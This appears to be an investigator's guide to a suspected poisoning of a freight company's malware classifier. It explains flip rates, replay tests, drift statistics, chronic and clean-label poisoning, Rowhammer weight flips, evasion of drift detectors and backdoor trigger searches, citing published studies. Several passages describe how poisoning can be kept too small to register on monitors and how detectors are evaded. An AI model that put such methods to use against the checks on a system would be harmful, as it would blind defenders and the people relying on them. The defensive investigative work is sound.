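| Model and test collection | Flips when trained on all data so far | Flips when updated with new data only |
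|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, ELSA | 1.16% | 3.17% |
| Small neural network, TESSERACT | 0.54% | 2.92% |
| Linear model, ELSA | 2.38% | 6.13% |
| Deeper neural network, ELSA | 2.91% | 7.08% |

Ordinary updates therefore produced from about 1 flip in 185 malicious apps to 1 in 14. The rate depends heavily on how the owner updates the model, and a company that retrains monthly on Windows files may get quite different numbers, so an investigator shouldn't take a normal rate from the literature.

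A company can measure its own rate from its archive. It runs the malicious files in its reference set through each pair of successive models from a period it believes was clean, and counts the files that the older model caught and the newer one missed. Each model needs its own extraction code and threshold. The company should break the count down by malware family, because the total doesn't show whether the misses are spread across many families or concentrated in one. The rate will vary between updates, so the company should keep the rate for each update as well as the average.

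Owners can also reduce flips. During training, Ghiani and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old model's verdicts, especially the correct ones. On the ELSA collection, this cut the small network's flip rate from 3.17% to 1.05% when it learned only from new data. On TESSERACT, the flip rate fell from 2.92% to 1.75%, but so did the share of malware detected, from 84.89% to 81.30%. A lower normal flip rate also makes unusual flips easier for investigators to notice.

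### Forty-five missed files from one family

The freight company's reference set contains 3,000 malicious files, 60 from each of 50 families. Over the twelve updates before March, an average of 0.4% of these files went from caught to missed with each update. That is 12 files per update, or 0.24 per family. An analyst identifies the installer as belonging to one of the 50 families. February's model catches all 60 reference files from that family, but March's misses 45 of them.

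A loss of 45 files out of 60 is far outside the normal range in the company's own history. Twelve updates and 50 families give 600 results, and the largest loss in any of them was five files. This is a fairer comparison than a calculation that assumes each file flipped independently with a probability of 0.4%. That calculation puts the chance of losing 45 or more at less than one in 10^90, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence because files in one family resemble each other, so a small shift in the model can flip many of them together.

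Whatever changed in March mainly affected this family. The other 49 families lost nine files in total, when about 12 would be normal. A general fault, such as a change to the extraction code, would probably have affected more than one family. A disguise on the installer can't explain the result either, because the 60 reference files were in storage long before the attack and nobody had altered them.

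This rules out chance as a reasonable explanation, but it does not show that anyone intended the change. An antivirus vendor might have reclassified the family as nuisance advertising software, and the company's label feed might then have recorded it as harmless. March's model would have learned from those labels that such files were safe. The person who signed in to the training server in late February could also have changed the labels on purpose, with the same effect on the 60 files. To choose between these explanations, the company has to trace the training records and find out who changed the labels.

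A normal detection rate for the family would not have ruled out poisoning either. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, poisoning aimed at a single file did not affect detection of related files. If March's model had caught all 60 reference files and missed only the installer, the cause might equally have been that kind of poisoning, a disguise tuned to the new model, or an innocent flip, which happens to one known malicious file in 250 at each update. The next step would then have been to test the model for a trigger.

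### How these checks can mislead

The replay test needs at least one model from before the poisoning. If the archive starts after the poisoning, every version misses the file, and the result looks the same as evasion or a new kind of attack. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, the security company's annual review of its investigations, intruders had gone undetected for more than six months in about 15% of the 2025 cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A company that retrains monthly and keeps only its last six models could have lost every clean one by then.

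A classifier from another source can help when all the company's versions miss a file. If an independently trained model easily catches the file, a new kind of attack becomes less likely and a fault in the company's training data becomes more likely. But different models miss different files, and the outside model may have learned from the same poisoned public feed.

Logs can be incomplete or false. Mandiant reports that removing traces of an intrusion is consistently among the most common techniques it sees. But a missing log doesn't prove tampering. Sophos found that missing logs were one of the most common problems in its cases, usually because the logs were unavailable. Cases in which logs had expired doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep them for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours. With a seven-day limit, the freight company's firewall records of the late-February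 sign-in would have expired before the installer arrived. Investigators should compare the logs on a machine with any copies sent elsewhere at the time, since an intruder is less likely to have altered both.

A change to the feature-extraction code can make the replay test give the wrong answer. Suppose a March library update garbled the installer's features, and the company kept its old models but not its old code. February's model would also miss the installer when run with today's code, and investigators would wrongly conclude that the problem began before March. If the company stored the features of similar files in February, investigators can recompute those features with today's code and look for differences.

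The hardest change to find is one made in memory, because the model file on disk stays intact and its hash still matches. An intruder with enough control over a machine may be able to edit the running model directly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that a model in memory can also be changed without administrator rights. The attack was demonstrated on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor used to run AI models. It used Rowhammer, a technique that reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring cells, flipping a stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse.

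The attack produced eight bit flips across the four memory banks tested. A single flip was enough to reduce accuracy by 56% to 80%, depending on which of five image-recognition models was attacked. The damage is so large because, in the 16-bit format the models used, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent can multiply a small weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 then becomes about 655, which can dominate the rest of the calculation.

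The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must run programs on the same graphics processor as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share one. The attacker must also get the victim's data placed in a vulnerable part of the processor's memory. Lin and colleagues assumed, too, that error-correcting memory was switched off. Their experiment did not cover classifiers that run on the main processors of a company's own laptops, although other researchers have flipped bits in ordinary computer memory.

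A fault like this would be easy to spot on a reference set, because the model would fail on files of every kind rather than missing one malware family and handling the others normally. But Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that used bit flips to plant backdoors, so a targeted change in memory can't be ruled out.

To test for a change in memory, the investigators score the installer and the reference set with the classifier still running on the laptop, and again on a clean machine with the same model file, settings and extraction code. Different scores would point to such a change. If the laptop has restarted and nobody copied its memory first, the only trace may be a logged score that the approved model cannot reproduce.

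## What shifts in inputs, scores and alerts can show

The freight company's replay tests showed that its March model no longer recognises one malware family, but not what else changed that month. Investigators can look for other changes by comparing the distributions of incoming files, model scores and training labels in February and March, meaning the share of records that falls into each range of values. These comparisons take little enough computing power to run daily, but they are easy to over-interpret because a large shift often has a harmless cause and a well-planned attack may cause hardly any shift.

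### Two measures of a shift

To calculate the population stability index (PSI), an analyst divides the values into bins and compares each bin's share of the records before and after:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 50% of February's files were small, 30% medium and 20% large, and in March the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%. The small files contribute −0.10 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50), or 0.022. The medium files contribute nothing, and the large ones contribute 0.10 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or 0.041. The index is about 0.063. By a convention from credit scoring, under 0.1 counts as a small change and over 0.25 as a large one. Those limits are not based on attacks, so at best they help decide which features to inspect first.

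The formula can't be computed if a bin is empty in either month, because it then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small share, and the size of that share can determine the result.

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is calculated without bins. For every possible value, the analyst finds the shares of old and new records at or below it. The statistic is the largest gap between those two shares. In the example, small files made up 50% of February's total and 40% of March's, a gap of 0.10. The gap at the top of the medium range is also 0.10 (80% against 70%).

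Whether a gap of that size could be due to chance depends on the number of records. With 1,000 files in each month, chance produces a gap above roughly 0.061 only 5% of the time. With a million files in each, that limit falls to 0.0019. A company that scores a million files a day will find "statistically significant" shifts almost every day, most of them too small to matter. Testing many features makes this worse. With 2,568 features and a 5% limit, about 128 would exceed the limit even if nothing had changed. A more useful test compares each month's shift with the shifts in earlier months that the company believes were clean.

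Analysts normally apply both measures to one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. For example, large unsigned files could become twice as common while the overall shares of large files and unsigned files stay the same.

### Separate measurements for each stage and class

Inputs, scores, alerts and labels can shift independently, and the combination narrows down where to look.

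| What shifted | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Inputs | New software, new malware, a new source of files, or a change in the extraction code |
| Scores, but not inputs | The model, or a change in how features combine |
| Alerts, but not scores | The threshold and the exception list |
| Labels, but not inputs | The label feed, the analysts' labelling rules, or edits to stored labels |

*Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) similarly distinguishes two kinds of drift in terms of probability. One changes only which inputs arrive, while the other changes the relation between an input and its correct label, and so moves the boundary the classifier should have learned. A shift in inputs alone may be harmless, so an alarm based only on inputs will often be false.

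The investigators should also measure each class separately, because malicious files are usually a small minority. Suppose 1% of incoming files are malicious and the classifier's detection rate falls from 95% to 45%, but it still flags 0.1% of harmless files. The share of all files above the alert threshold falls from 1.05% to 0.55%. With one bin above the threshold and one below, the index is only 0.003 for all files but 1.57 for the malicious files alone.

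Splitting live data by class requires labels, which arrive late. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that labelling even 0.01% of a large stream of web data would take analysts eight hours. The freight company also treats unflagged files as harmless after 30 days, so missed malware ends up in the harmless class and the detection rate looks better than it is. To correct for this, analysts need to examine a random sample of the files that raised no alert.

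An index calculated over a whole class can hide a large change in one malware family. Of the 3,000 malicious files in the company's reference set, the March model missed 54 that February's had caught, 45 of them from the installer's family. If February's model had caught 95% of the set and March's caught no additional files, the index for the malicious class would be about 0.006, even though detection within the family fell from 100% to 25%.

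### Poisoning too small to register

Suppose someone adds ten poisoned records to a training set of a million, and all ten fall into a bin that holds 20% of the data. The bin grows from 200,000 records to 200,010, and its share rises from 20% to 20.0008%. It contributes 0.000008 × ln(1.00004), or 3.2 in 10 billion, to the index. The other bins together add 0.8 in 10 billion, for a total of about 4 in 10 billion.

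Two clean random samples of a million records each from the same source, sorted into ten bins, would on average give an index of about 0.000018, which is 45,000 times the effect of the poison. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would not reveal the poison either, because the ten records can change it by at most 0.000008, and the threshold for ruling out chance is about 240 times higher.

Much larger attacks would also pass. In the simulated scanning service described in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, poison made up 0.06% of the training data per target. If it all fell into a bin holding 20% of the data, the index would be about 0.0000014. Even the poison that reduced detection to zero in experiments by Shapira and colleagues, which made up 8.7% of the training set, would produce an index of only 0.027.

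Poisoned data is easier to find in a smaller subset of the records. Ten unusual records are conspicuous among the 50 that one contributor supplied. Similarly, if 600 of a malware family's 900 records were relabelled from malicious to harmless, the harmless share of a million-record set would rise by 0.06 percentage points, but the family's harmless share would rise from zero to two-thirds. It is hard to know which subset to examine, but if the detector missed a malicious file from a known family, investigators can start with that family's records.

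A trigger made of previously unseen values is also easy to find, by listing new values that appear in several records. Attackers can avoid this by choosing common values. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger on a botnet traffic detector in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. They kept only the poisoned models in which the attack worked more than 75% of the time. Among these, triggers made of common values succeeded 78% to 86% of the time and triggers made of rare values 77% to 80%, so an attacker may lose little by using common values.

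### Gradual and abrupt change

The speed of a measurable shift seems to be a useful clue to its cause. In their May 2025 guidance, NSA and its partners say that if changes are slow and gradual, it is "more likely that the model is experiencing data drift", while if they are "abrupt and dramatic", it is "more likely that an actor is trying to compromise the model". Both statements are about likelihood, so speed alone doesn't prove either drift or poisoning.

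The guidance bases the rule on the idea that attackers often want large effects quickly, but it gives no measurements to support the rule. Its list of causes of drift also includes events that can be sudden, such as a merger, which can create new patterns of data access that a classifier mistakes for an attack.

Attackers can also poison an intrusion detector gradually by exploiting its owner's habit of retraining it. *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes one such attack, called chronic poisoning. The attacker starts with records at the outer edge of the normal training data and pushes each one outwards, towards the boundary between normal and abnormal. If the current model calls the result abnormal, the attacker steps back and continues in steps a third as long. Records that end up close to the boundary but still pass as normal go into the next training set. Retraining then moves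 the boundary a little further into the abnormal region, and the attacker repeats the process against the new model.

Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds of this on three collections of network traffic. The table shows the accuracy of three standard types of model on one of them, Kyoto 2006+, which was recorded from servers and decoy machines at Kyoto University.

| Model | Before the attack | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
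|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 98.9% | 93.0% | 76.3% | 53.8% |
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 93.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 95.4% | 64.8% | 61.8% | 57.0% |

The support vector machine lost just over one percentage point per round over the first five rounds. An owner who retrained monthly could easily mistake this five-month decline for ordinary ageing. The naive Bayes model lost 30 points over the same rounds, so the same slow attack can look gradual or abrupt depending on the model it targets.

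The experiment by Li and colleagues favours the attacker in some ways. It assumes that the attacker knows the training data, and it sets the poisoning ratio at 7%, which is a lot of data to inject without anyone noticing. But the labels would not be an obstacle at the freight company, because its 30-day rule would mark such records as harmless. Li and colleagues compare their attack to the "boil frog" attack on anomaly detectors, which Rubinstein and colleagues described in 2009. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe a similar threat to industrial plants, in which an attacker who controls some of the sensors changes their readings so slowly that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector raises an alarm.

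A sudden change is not reliable evidence of an attack either, because harmless changes are often sudden. Yudin and colleagues give the example of a newly installed network application, whose traffic an intrusion detector may mistake for malicious. If the freight company put new dispatch software on all 3,000 computers one Monday, the mix of incoming files would change sharply within a day. The company could quickly trace the change to the new software using the IT department's change records and the publisher's signature on the new files.

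That explanation would cover most of the new files, but perhaps not all of them. Yudin and colleagues warn that a few poisoned samples can go unnoticed among many drifting ones, and may enter the new training set if the drift prompts the owner to retrain. An attacker who knows about a software rollout could time a submission to coincide with it.

The release schedule can also make a slow change look sudden. A model retrained monthly can change only once a month, so its detection rate moves in steps even if its training data changed slowly. The freight company lost detection of one family abruptly because a new model went live on 6 March, but the records responsible could have arrived over many weeks. The investigators should therefore check when records entered the training store and when their labels changed, as well as when detection fell. A sudden shift in those records is useful mainly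 because investigators can compare its date with those of feed updates, code changes and the late-February sign-in.

### Three marks of adversarial drift

Investigators can learn more from the pattern of a shift than from its speed. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three features that distinguish drift caused by attackers from ordinary drift: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the deployed model, and it lowers that model's performance.

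| Mark | How to test it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the malicious class moves | Compute the index separately for confirmed malicious and confirmed harmless files | A new malware family whose authors never tested it against this classifier |
| The movement depends on the deployed model | Score the missed files with a model that attackers could not query | Poisoning, or an ordinary weakness in the deployed model |
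| The deployed model's performance falls | Compare detection rates on freshly labelled samples from before and after | Many kinds of ordinary drift |

The second mark is the most informative and the hardest to test. Sethi and Kantardzic propose splitting the features between two models, with the informative ones shared evenly. One model gives the verdicts, and the owner keeps the other hidden. Attackers can learn by trial and error what the first model accepts, but they learn nothing about the second. If they adapt to the first model, the two models will disagree more often. The owner measures the normal rate of disagreement on the training data and investigates when the current rate is more than three standard deviations away from it.

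To test this, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated an attacker who sends trial inputs to the classifier, notes which ones it accepts, and builds the attack from those it accepts most confidently. The hidden model detected the attack on all four datasets. An earlier method that counts inputs near the classifier's boundary detected none, because the attacker stayed away from the boundary. On a dataset of phishing websites, average accuracy was 68.9% if the owner did nothing and 91.3% if the owner retrained after the hidden model's alarm, which required labels for 2.5% of the data.

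Every stream in that test contained an attack, so the test measures how well the method detects attacks but not how often it raises false alarms. Half of the inputs were malicious, a far higher share than most companies see. The model that gives the verdicts also has to work with only half the features. A company that had no hidden model during the suspected attack can train one afterwards on different features, using data from before the attack, and score the missed files with it.

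Evasion, the kind of drift that Sethi and Kantardzic simulate, shows all three marks, so the marks are evidence of an adversary but not proof of poisoning. Clean-label backdoor poisoning may lack the first mark, because the attacker changes the harmless class in the training set by planting harmless programs that contain a trigger. Investigators should therefore compare classes in the training snapshots as well as in the incoming files. A new, repeated pattern among harmless training records would point towards poisoning, while a change confined to incoming malicious files would fit evasion better.

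### Drift detectors that score single files

The index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic describe whole batches of files, whereas a drift detector scores each file by how much it differs from the training data, so that analysts can examine the files that differ most. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on two of these detectors, CADE and Transcendent.

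CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals from it. Training also pulls files of the same class together in this compressed space and pushes the classes apart. For each class, CADE finds the centre and the median distance of the training files from it. It then scores a new file against each class:

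anomaly score = |file's distance from the centre − median distance| ÷ (b × median distance)

where b is a fixed constant. The file's overall score is the lowest of its scores across the classes, so a file ranks as drifted only if it is unlike every class.

For each class, Transcendent calculates the share of the class's training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. The share for the predicted class is the file's credibility, and its confidence is one minus the highest share for any other class. Transcendent multiplies the two, and a low product indicates drift. For example, if a file is predicted to be harmless and has a share of 0.60 for harmless and 0.05 for malicious, the product is 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.57. Another file predicted to be harmless, with shares of 0.04 and 0.03, gets 0.04 × 0.97, or about 0.04, and goes to an analyst.

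The version of Transcendent that Yang and colleagues tested measures fit by distance from the boundary between the classes, so it rates a file far out on the harmless side as typical. CADE may rank the same file as drifted because the file is far from the centre of the harmless class.

The experiments, at the University of Toronto, used Windows programs from the Bodmas collection and Android apps from Androzoo. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier, a small neural network, on 22,306 Windows files dating up to September 2019 or on 45,489 Android apps from 2019. The detector then ranked new files against a collection from one later month, which held 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 apps. Analysts inspected the 500 most drifted files and blocked any malware among them. To succeed, a malicious file had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the top 500. Those 500 files equalled 8% of the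 Windows collection and 12% of the Android one, a far larger share than a company with a million files a day could inspect.

The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build imitations of the defender's models. The attacker then used these imitations to find a single set of changes to apply to every malicious file. The changes could only increase feature values, because removing parts of a file might break the program. For Windows files, only 17 of 2,381 features were safe to change.

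Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. When the attacker used an imitation of the classifier to design changes to Windows files, the attack success rate rose from 77.7% with the smallest changes to 100% with the largest. With CADE in place, success sometimes fell as the changes grew, because large changes produced combinations of feature values unlike anything in the training data, and the autoencoder placed those files far from the harmless centre. Large changes designed with the imitation classifier worked better against the version of Transcendent built on the same autoencoder, because they pushed files further from the boundary.

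Yang and colleagues also tried clean-label backdoor poisoning, using the same set of changes as the trigger. Adding more poisoned records sometimes made the attack less successful against the detectors that used an autoencoder. They attribute this to limited room near the harmless centre. The autoencoder must keep the poisoned records apart to rebuild each one, so it learns to place files with the trigger further out, where they look more anomalous.

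Their measurements support this only in part. With one trigger design for Windows files, increasing the poison from 100 records to 1,000 roughly doubled the average distance from the harmless centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. With another design, based on the imitation classifier, the distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67.

A pattern found in both a malicious file and the training data can still work largely as an ordinary disguise. The largest changes to Windows files fooled an unpoisoned classifier every time, so poisoning could not raise the success rate. With the smallest changes, 1,000 poisoned records raised it from 77.7% to 85.5%. To find out whether the poison mattered, investigators need to score the file with a model trained without the suspect records.

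These results justify examining a file with a high drift score, but not treating a file with a low score as safe. A high score also doesn't show whether the cause is poisoning or natural drift. When Yudin and colleagues applied CADE to Android malware, poisoned and naturally drifting samples were scattered across the same regions of its compressed space. DUBIOUS, a detector designed for poison, handled natural drift poorly. On botnet traffic, it caught 96% of poisoned samples with an overall error rate of 32%. The error rate rose to 72% when Yudin and colleagues tested it with Gmail traffic, which they had left out of the classifier's training data to represent new software.

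They propose adding noise to the input instead. The investigator replaces more and more of a file's influential features with values from other files and measures how far the classifier's malware score moves. If a trigger is holding the score down, damaging it should change the score sharply. In one test, the scores of poisoned samples moved by about 225%, those of the unfamiliar Gmail traffic by about 150%, and those of familiar traffic by 25% to 75%. The best cut-off across their models was around 140% to 160%, so some new but harmless software would fall close to it. Still, unlike a drift score alone, the method gives an investigator a reason to suspect a trigger in a particular file.

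### Attacks that raise false alarms

To waste analysts' time, an attacker can also make harmless inputs look harmful. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) demonstrates this on networks of industrial sensors. The attacker controls one sensor and sends genuine readings in valid messages, but pads the messages with blank spaces and alters the topic names. Four publicly available intrusion detectors labelled between 80.19% and 100% of these harmless messages as attacks, though all four had classified the original messages correctly.

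The crafted messages were also further from normal traffic than real attacks were. Ahsan and Liu measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the PSI when the divergences in both directions are added. The divergence was 0.62 for the crafted messages and between 0.014 and 0.020 for the five types of real attack they compared. An analyst who investigated the largest shifts first would start with the crafted messages, which were harmless.

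The effect on analysts is less clear. Ahsan and Liu simulated a team that can investigate 120 alerts an hour and receives 115 to 119. They report that the false alarms increased the waiting time of genuine alerts from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a day. But they describe this figure as cumulative. Such a team receives about 2,800 alerts a day, so the extra two hours would amount to a few seconds per alert. The simulation also held the total number of alerts constant, so false alarms replaced genuine ones instead of adding to them. A real flood of false alarms could be much worse. For example, if 20 an hour came on top of 119 other alerts, the team would fall behind by 19 alerts every hour.

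Ahsan and Liu retrained one of the four detectors on a small number of correctly labelled crafted messages. This stopped the false alarms but made the detector worse at catching some real attacks. The share of port scans it caught, in which an intruder looks for open services on a machine, fell from 51% to zero. Its detection of SQL injection, an attack on databases, fell from 92% to about 20%. Overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, a change few owners would question. An attacker could use false alarms to provoke this kind of retraining, although Ahsan and Liu did not test this.

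This attack lacks the first of Sethi and Kantardzic's marks, since it shifts the harmless class, so an investigator who required all three marks would rule out an adversary. A bad update or new software can also cause a wave of false alarms, so it helps to check whether the alarms come from one device or share one unusual feature, such as padding. The investigator should also look for genuine alerts waiting in the queue at the time, because the flood may have been cover for something else.

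### What an anomaly scan leaves to the reviewer

CoSAI's incident-response framework includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data. The playbook has two working steps. First, a program checks the training set for "distribution shift or label anomalies" and, by default, counts a record as anomalous if it scores above 0.85. Then a person compares the results with known poisoning patterns, such as backdoor signatures, and has to "confirm poisoning likelihood". The playbook's text does not define the anomaly score or explain how to confirm that likelihood.

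It is reasonable to leave the cause to a person, since none of the statistics can identify it. But telling the reviewer to confirm poisoning encourages them to consider only that explanation, and the playbook has no separate steps for drift or an accidental fault. At the freight company, the reviewer should have a list of recent software rollouts, the label vendor's change notices, the history of the extraction code and the sign-in log for the training server. For each group of anomalous records, the reviewer can then write down which of these events would explain it and what else they should find if that event was the cause. For instance, if the vendor reclassified a malware family, its other customers should have received the same new labels.

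The playbook also ends after the review, whatever the result. A team that followed it literally could close the case when no record exceeded the threshold, even though ten well-chosen records in a million might never exceed it.

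## Testing a suspect model for a hidden backdoor

The freight company's March model misses 45 of the 60 reference files from one malware family, even though nobody has added a trigger to them. Whoever signed in to the training server in late February could also have planted a backdoor using too few records to noticeably shift the data's distribution, so the investigators have to test the model itself to look for one.

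### Why accuracy stays normal

A standard accuracy test uses inputs without the trigger. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), based at the German branch of the defence company Thales, measured how little such a test reveals about a network intrusion classifier. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of network traffic. Each record describes a flow, which is one exchange between two machines, by more than 80 features such as its duration and packets per second. They trained a neural network with five hidden layers on 80% of the records to tell benign flows from attacks such as password guessing and botnet traffic, and tested it on the other 20%.

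Spelter and colleagues then poisoned between 0.0005% and 1% of the training records, using one or two features as the trigger. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of attack flows carrying the trigger that the model labels benign. With a trigger made of two timing features, the rate reached 80% for password guessing with 0.002% of records poisoned, and 100% for botnet traffic with 0.005%. Accuracy on unmodified traffic stayed at about 97%.

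The paper reports that poisoning 0.001% of records, or ten in a million, is enough to plant a backdoor, but this depends on the trigger and the attack. With some timing features as the trigger, the success rate was already close to its maximum at the lowest levels of poison. In one test on password guessing, however, the rate was 28% at 0.001% poison, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%.

Enlarging the test set would not help. If triggered flows made up ten in a million of the test set as well, misjudging all of them would lower accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, however large the set.

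### Changing one feature at a time

Spelter and colleagues search for the trigger by changing one feature at a time in a sample of attack flows. For each feature, they record the smallest change that makes enough of those flows pass as benign:

smallest change = smallest |δ| for which (flows now labelled benign ÷ flows tested) ≥ τ

Here δ is the size of the change and τ is the required success rate, for example 0.8. Suppose that adding 1 to a feature makes 120 of 1,000 attack flows pass, adding 2 makes 450 pass, and adding 3 makes 830 pass. If those were the only changes tried, the smallest change that reaches a success rate of 0.8 would be 3.

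Investigators don't know how the attacker altered the feature, so the search tries three methods: adding δ to the existing value, replacing the value with δ, and replacing it with a value drawn from real benign flows. The paper's formula leaves out attacks that the model already labels benign, but its pseudo-code includes them. Leaving them out is safer, because otherwise the model's ordinary misses count as successes.

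The search alone is not enough, because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. When Spelter and colleagues used packets per second in the reply direction as the trigger, that feature ranked 21st. It had to change by 4.0 to get attacks past the model, whereas the top-ranked feature, which nobody had poisoned, had to change by only 0.48.

Features also depend on one another. Longer gaps between packets make the whole flow longer, so a search that changes only one of these numbers may find a "trigger" that no real traffic could contain. Investigators need to check that somebody could produce the altered input.

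If investigators have the file that got through, they can also replace its feature values with ones typical of malware, a few at a time, until the alert returns. They can then copy the original values into other malicious files. If March's model passes most of those files and February's still catches them, the copied values are probably a trigger, although a disguise tuned to March's model could give the same result.

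### Comparing the suspect with a baseline model

To separate normal sensitivities from planted ones, Spelter and colleagues repeat the search on a baseline model. This has the same architecture as the suspect model but learns normal behaviour from a small set of records that the investigators trust. They compare the two models on each feature in two ways:

D = |smallest change for the suspect − smallest change for the baseline|

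A = |highest attack success rate for the suspect − highest attack success rate for the baseline|

The highest success rate is the best result from any of the three methods. The two differences are on different scales, so they divide each by the largest value found for any feature:

d = D ÷ largest D, and a = A ÷ largest A

score = (d + a + √(d² + a²)) ÷ 3

The table shows the four highest-scoring features in the test where the trigger was the flow's duration. The values of d and a follow from the published differences.

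| Feature | D | A | d | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Duration (poisoned) | 5.80 | 0.1625 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 1.070 |
| Active Min | 0.00 | 0.1850 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Flow IAT Std | 3.96 | 0.0350 | 0.683 | 0.189 | 0.527 |
| Flow Pkts/s | 1.02 | 0.1060 | 0.176 | 0.573 | 0.449 |

Flow Duration has the largest D, so its d is 1. Its a is 0.1625 ÷ 0.1850, or 0.878. The score is therefore (1 + 0.878 + √(1 + 0.772)) ÷ 3, which is 1.070, as published.

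The method was less successful when the trigger was Bwd IAT Tot, the total time between packets in the reply direction. It scored 0.889, second to the unpoisoned feature Bwd Pkts/s, the packet rate in the same direction, which scored 0.914. This may be because the two features measure closely related things. The result, from the paper's own table, contradicts its claim that the poisoned feature scored significantly higher than the others in every scenario. Investigators should therefore follow up several of the top features before deciding which training records to examine.

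### Why one feature always scores at least 0.667

Dividing by the largest difference guarantees a high score for some feature. The feature with the largest D gets d = 1, however small that difference is. Even if its a is zero, it scores (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.667. The same is true of the feature with the largest A. In the table above, for example, Active Min's score of 0.667 comes entirely from having the largest A.

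Two clean models trained from different random starting weights will nearly always differ slightly, so comparing them would also produce a feature with a score of at least 0.667. If one feature had both the largest D and the largest A, it would score (2 + √2) ÷ 3, or 1.138. That is higher than the 1.070 for Flow Duration, which was poisoned. The score can therefore rank suspect features, but it can't prove that anyone poisoned the model.

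Investigators can avoid this problem by keeping the undivided values of D and A and measuring how large they are in clean models. They train, say, 19 models on trusted data with different random starting weights, compare each with the same baseline, and record the largest D across all features in each comparison. If the suspect is also clean and was produced in the same way, its value has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20. Using the largest D also accounts for the number of features tested. If the investigators test A in the same way, the chance of a false alarm on at least one of the two measures rises to as much as 1 in 10.

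The 19 models have to resemble the suspect in everything except the possible poison. If they were trained on 50,000 records and the suspect on 2 million, the amount of data could explain any difference between them. The freight company could instead use its archive to measure how much each of the twelve earlier updates changed the model. But it would have only twelve comparisons, and an older poisoning could have affected some of them.

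Calibration doesn't help with triggers that the search never tries. Spelter and colleagues found that two features that were weak triggers separately could be a very reliable trigger together. Testing every pair is feasible with 80 features, which form 3,160 pairs. The 2,568 features of EMBER2024 form 3.3 million pairs and 2.8 billion sets of three, so investigators would have to choose which combinations to try.

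### Activations and trained detectors

Other tests examine the model's internals. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) divides tests of finished models into several types, including those that reconstruct the trigger, stimulate neurons, or train a second model to recognise backdoored ones.

Each neuron in a network responds to an input with a number called its activation. An investigator can look for neurons that respond strongly to one unusual pattern and hardly at all to anything else, or force individual neurons to high values and see whether the model's verdict changes. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes this kind of inspection as powerful when its assumptions hold, for example that only a few neurons respond to the trigger or that poisoned inputs form a compact group. It recommends using the method to decide which models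 to examine more closely. The method requires the model's weights and does not apply to decision-tree classifiers such as LightGBM, which have no neurons.

Activations can also help check a suspected trigger. Spelter and colleagues compared each neuron's response to inputs with and without the trigger, switched off the most affected neurons one by one, and briefly retrained the model on clean data. In the password-guessing test, the procedure reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1% at a poisoning rate of 0.002%, and from 100% to 1% at 0.01%. At 0.005%, 26% of attacks still succeeded. If switching off a few neurons stops the suspected trigger from working without reducing ordinary accuracy, the model probably handled that pattern separately from its main task.

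A trained detector is a classifier that takes other models as input. Its makers collect many clean and backdoored models and calculate statistics of their weights, such as the mean and the extremes in each layer. They use these statistics to train the detector to tell the two groups apart. The freight company would have to build such a collection itself and guess what kind of backdoor to plant.

| Test | What it requires | What it produces | Main weakness |
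|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search with a baseline | A model to run, samples of attacks and some trusted data | A specific feature and value that anyone can retest | Triggers that combine several features |
| Activation inspection | The weights of a neural network and sample inputs | Suspicious neurons or groups of inputs | Backdoors spread across many neurons |
| Trained detector | Many similar models, both clean and backdoored | A probability that the model has a backdoor | Kinds of model or attack that it has not seen |

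### TrojAI's results on malware and network traffic

The largest set of results on trained detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams submitted detectors, which the programme tested on models the teams had not seen. Most rounds involved images or language, but several used security classifiers.

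In the first security round, small networks classified PDF documents as malicious or harmless. The organisers used 9,000 harmless and 10,982 malicious documents, each described by 135 features. To poison a model, they set between 3 and 30 of the most influential features to common or rare values in some of the harmless documents and kept the correct labels. They kept an altered record only if software could turn it back into a valid PDF. In a second round, the models classified Android apps, and the triggers used only the permissions and hardware requirements that an app declares. In a third, the models recognised the traffic that controls a botnet. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists the botnet models as ResNet18 and ResNet34, which are much deeper than the PDF classifiers.

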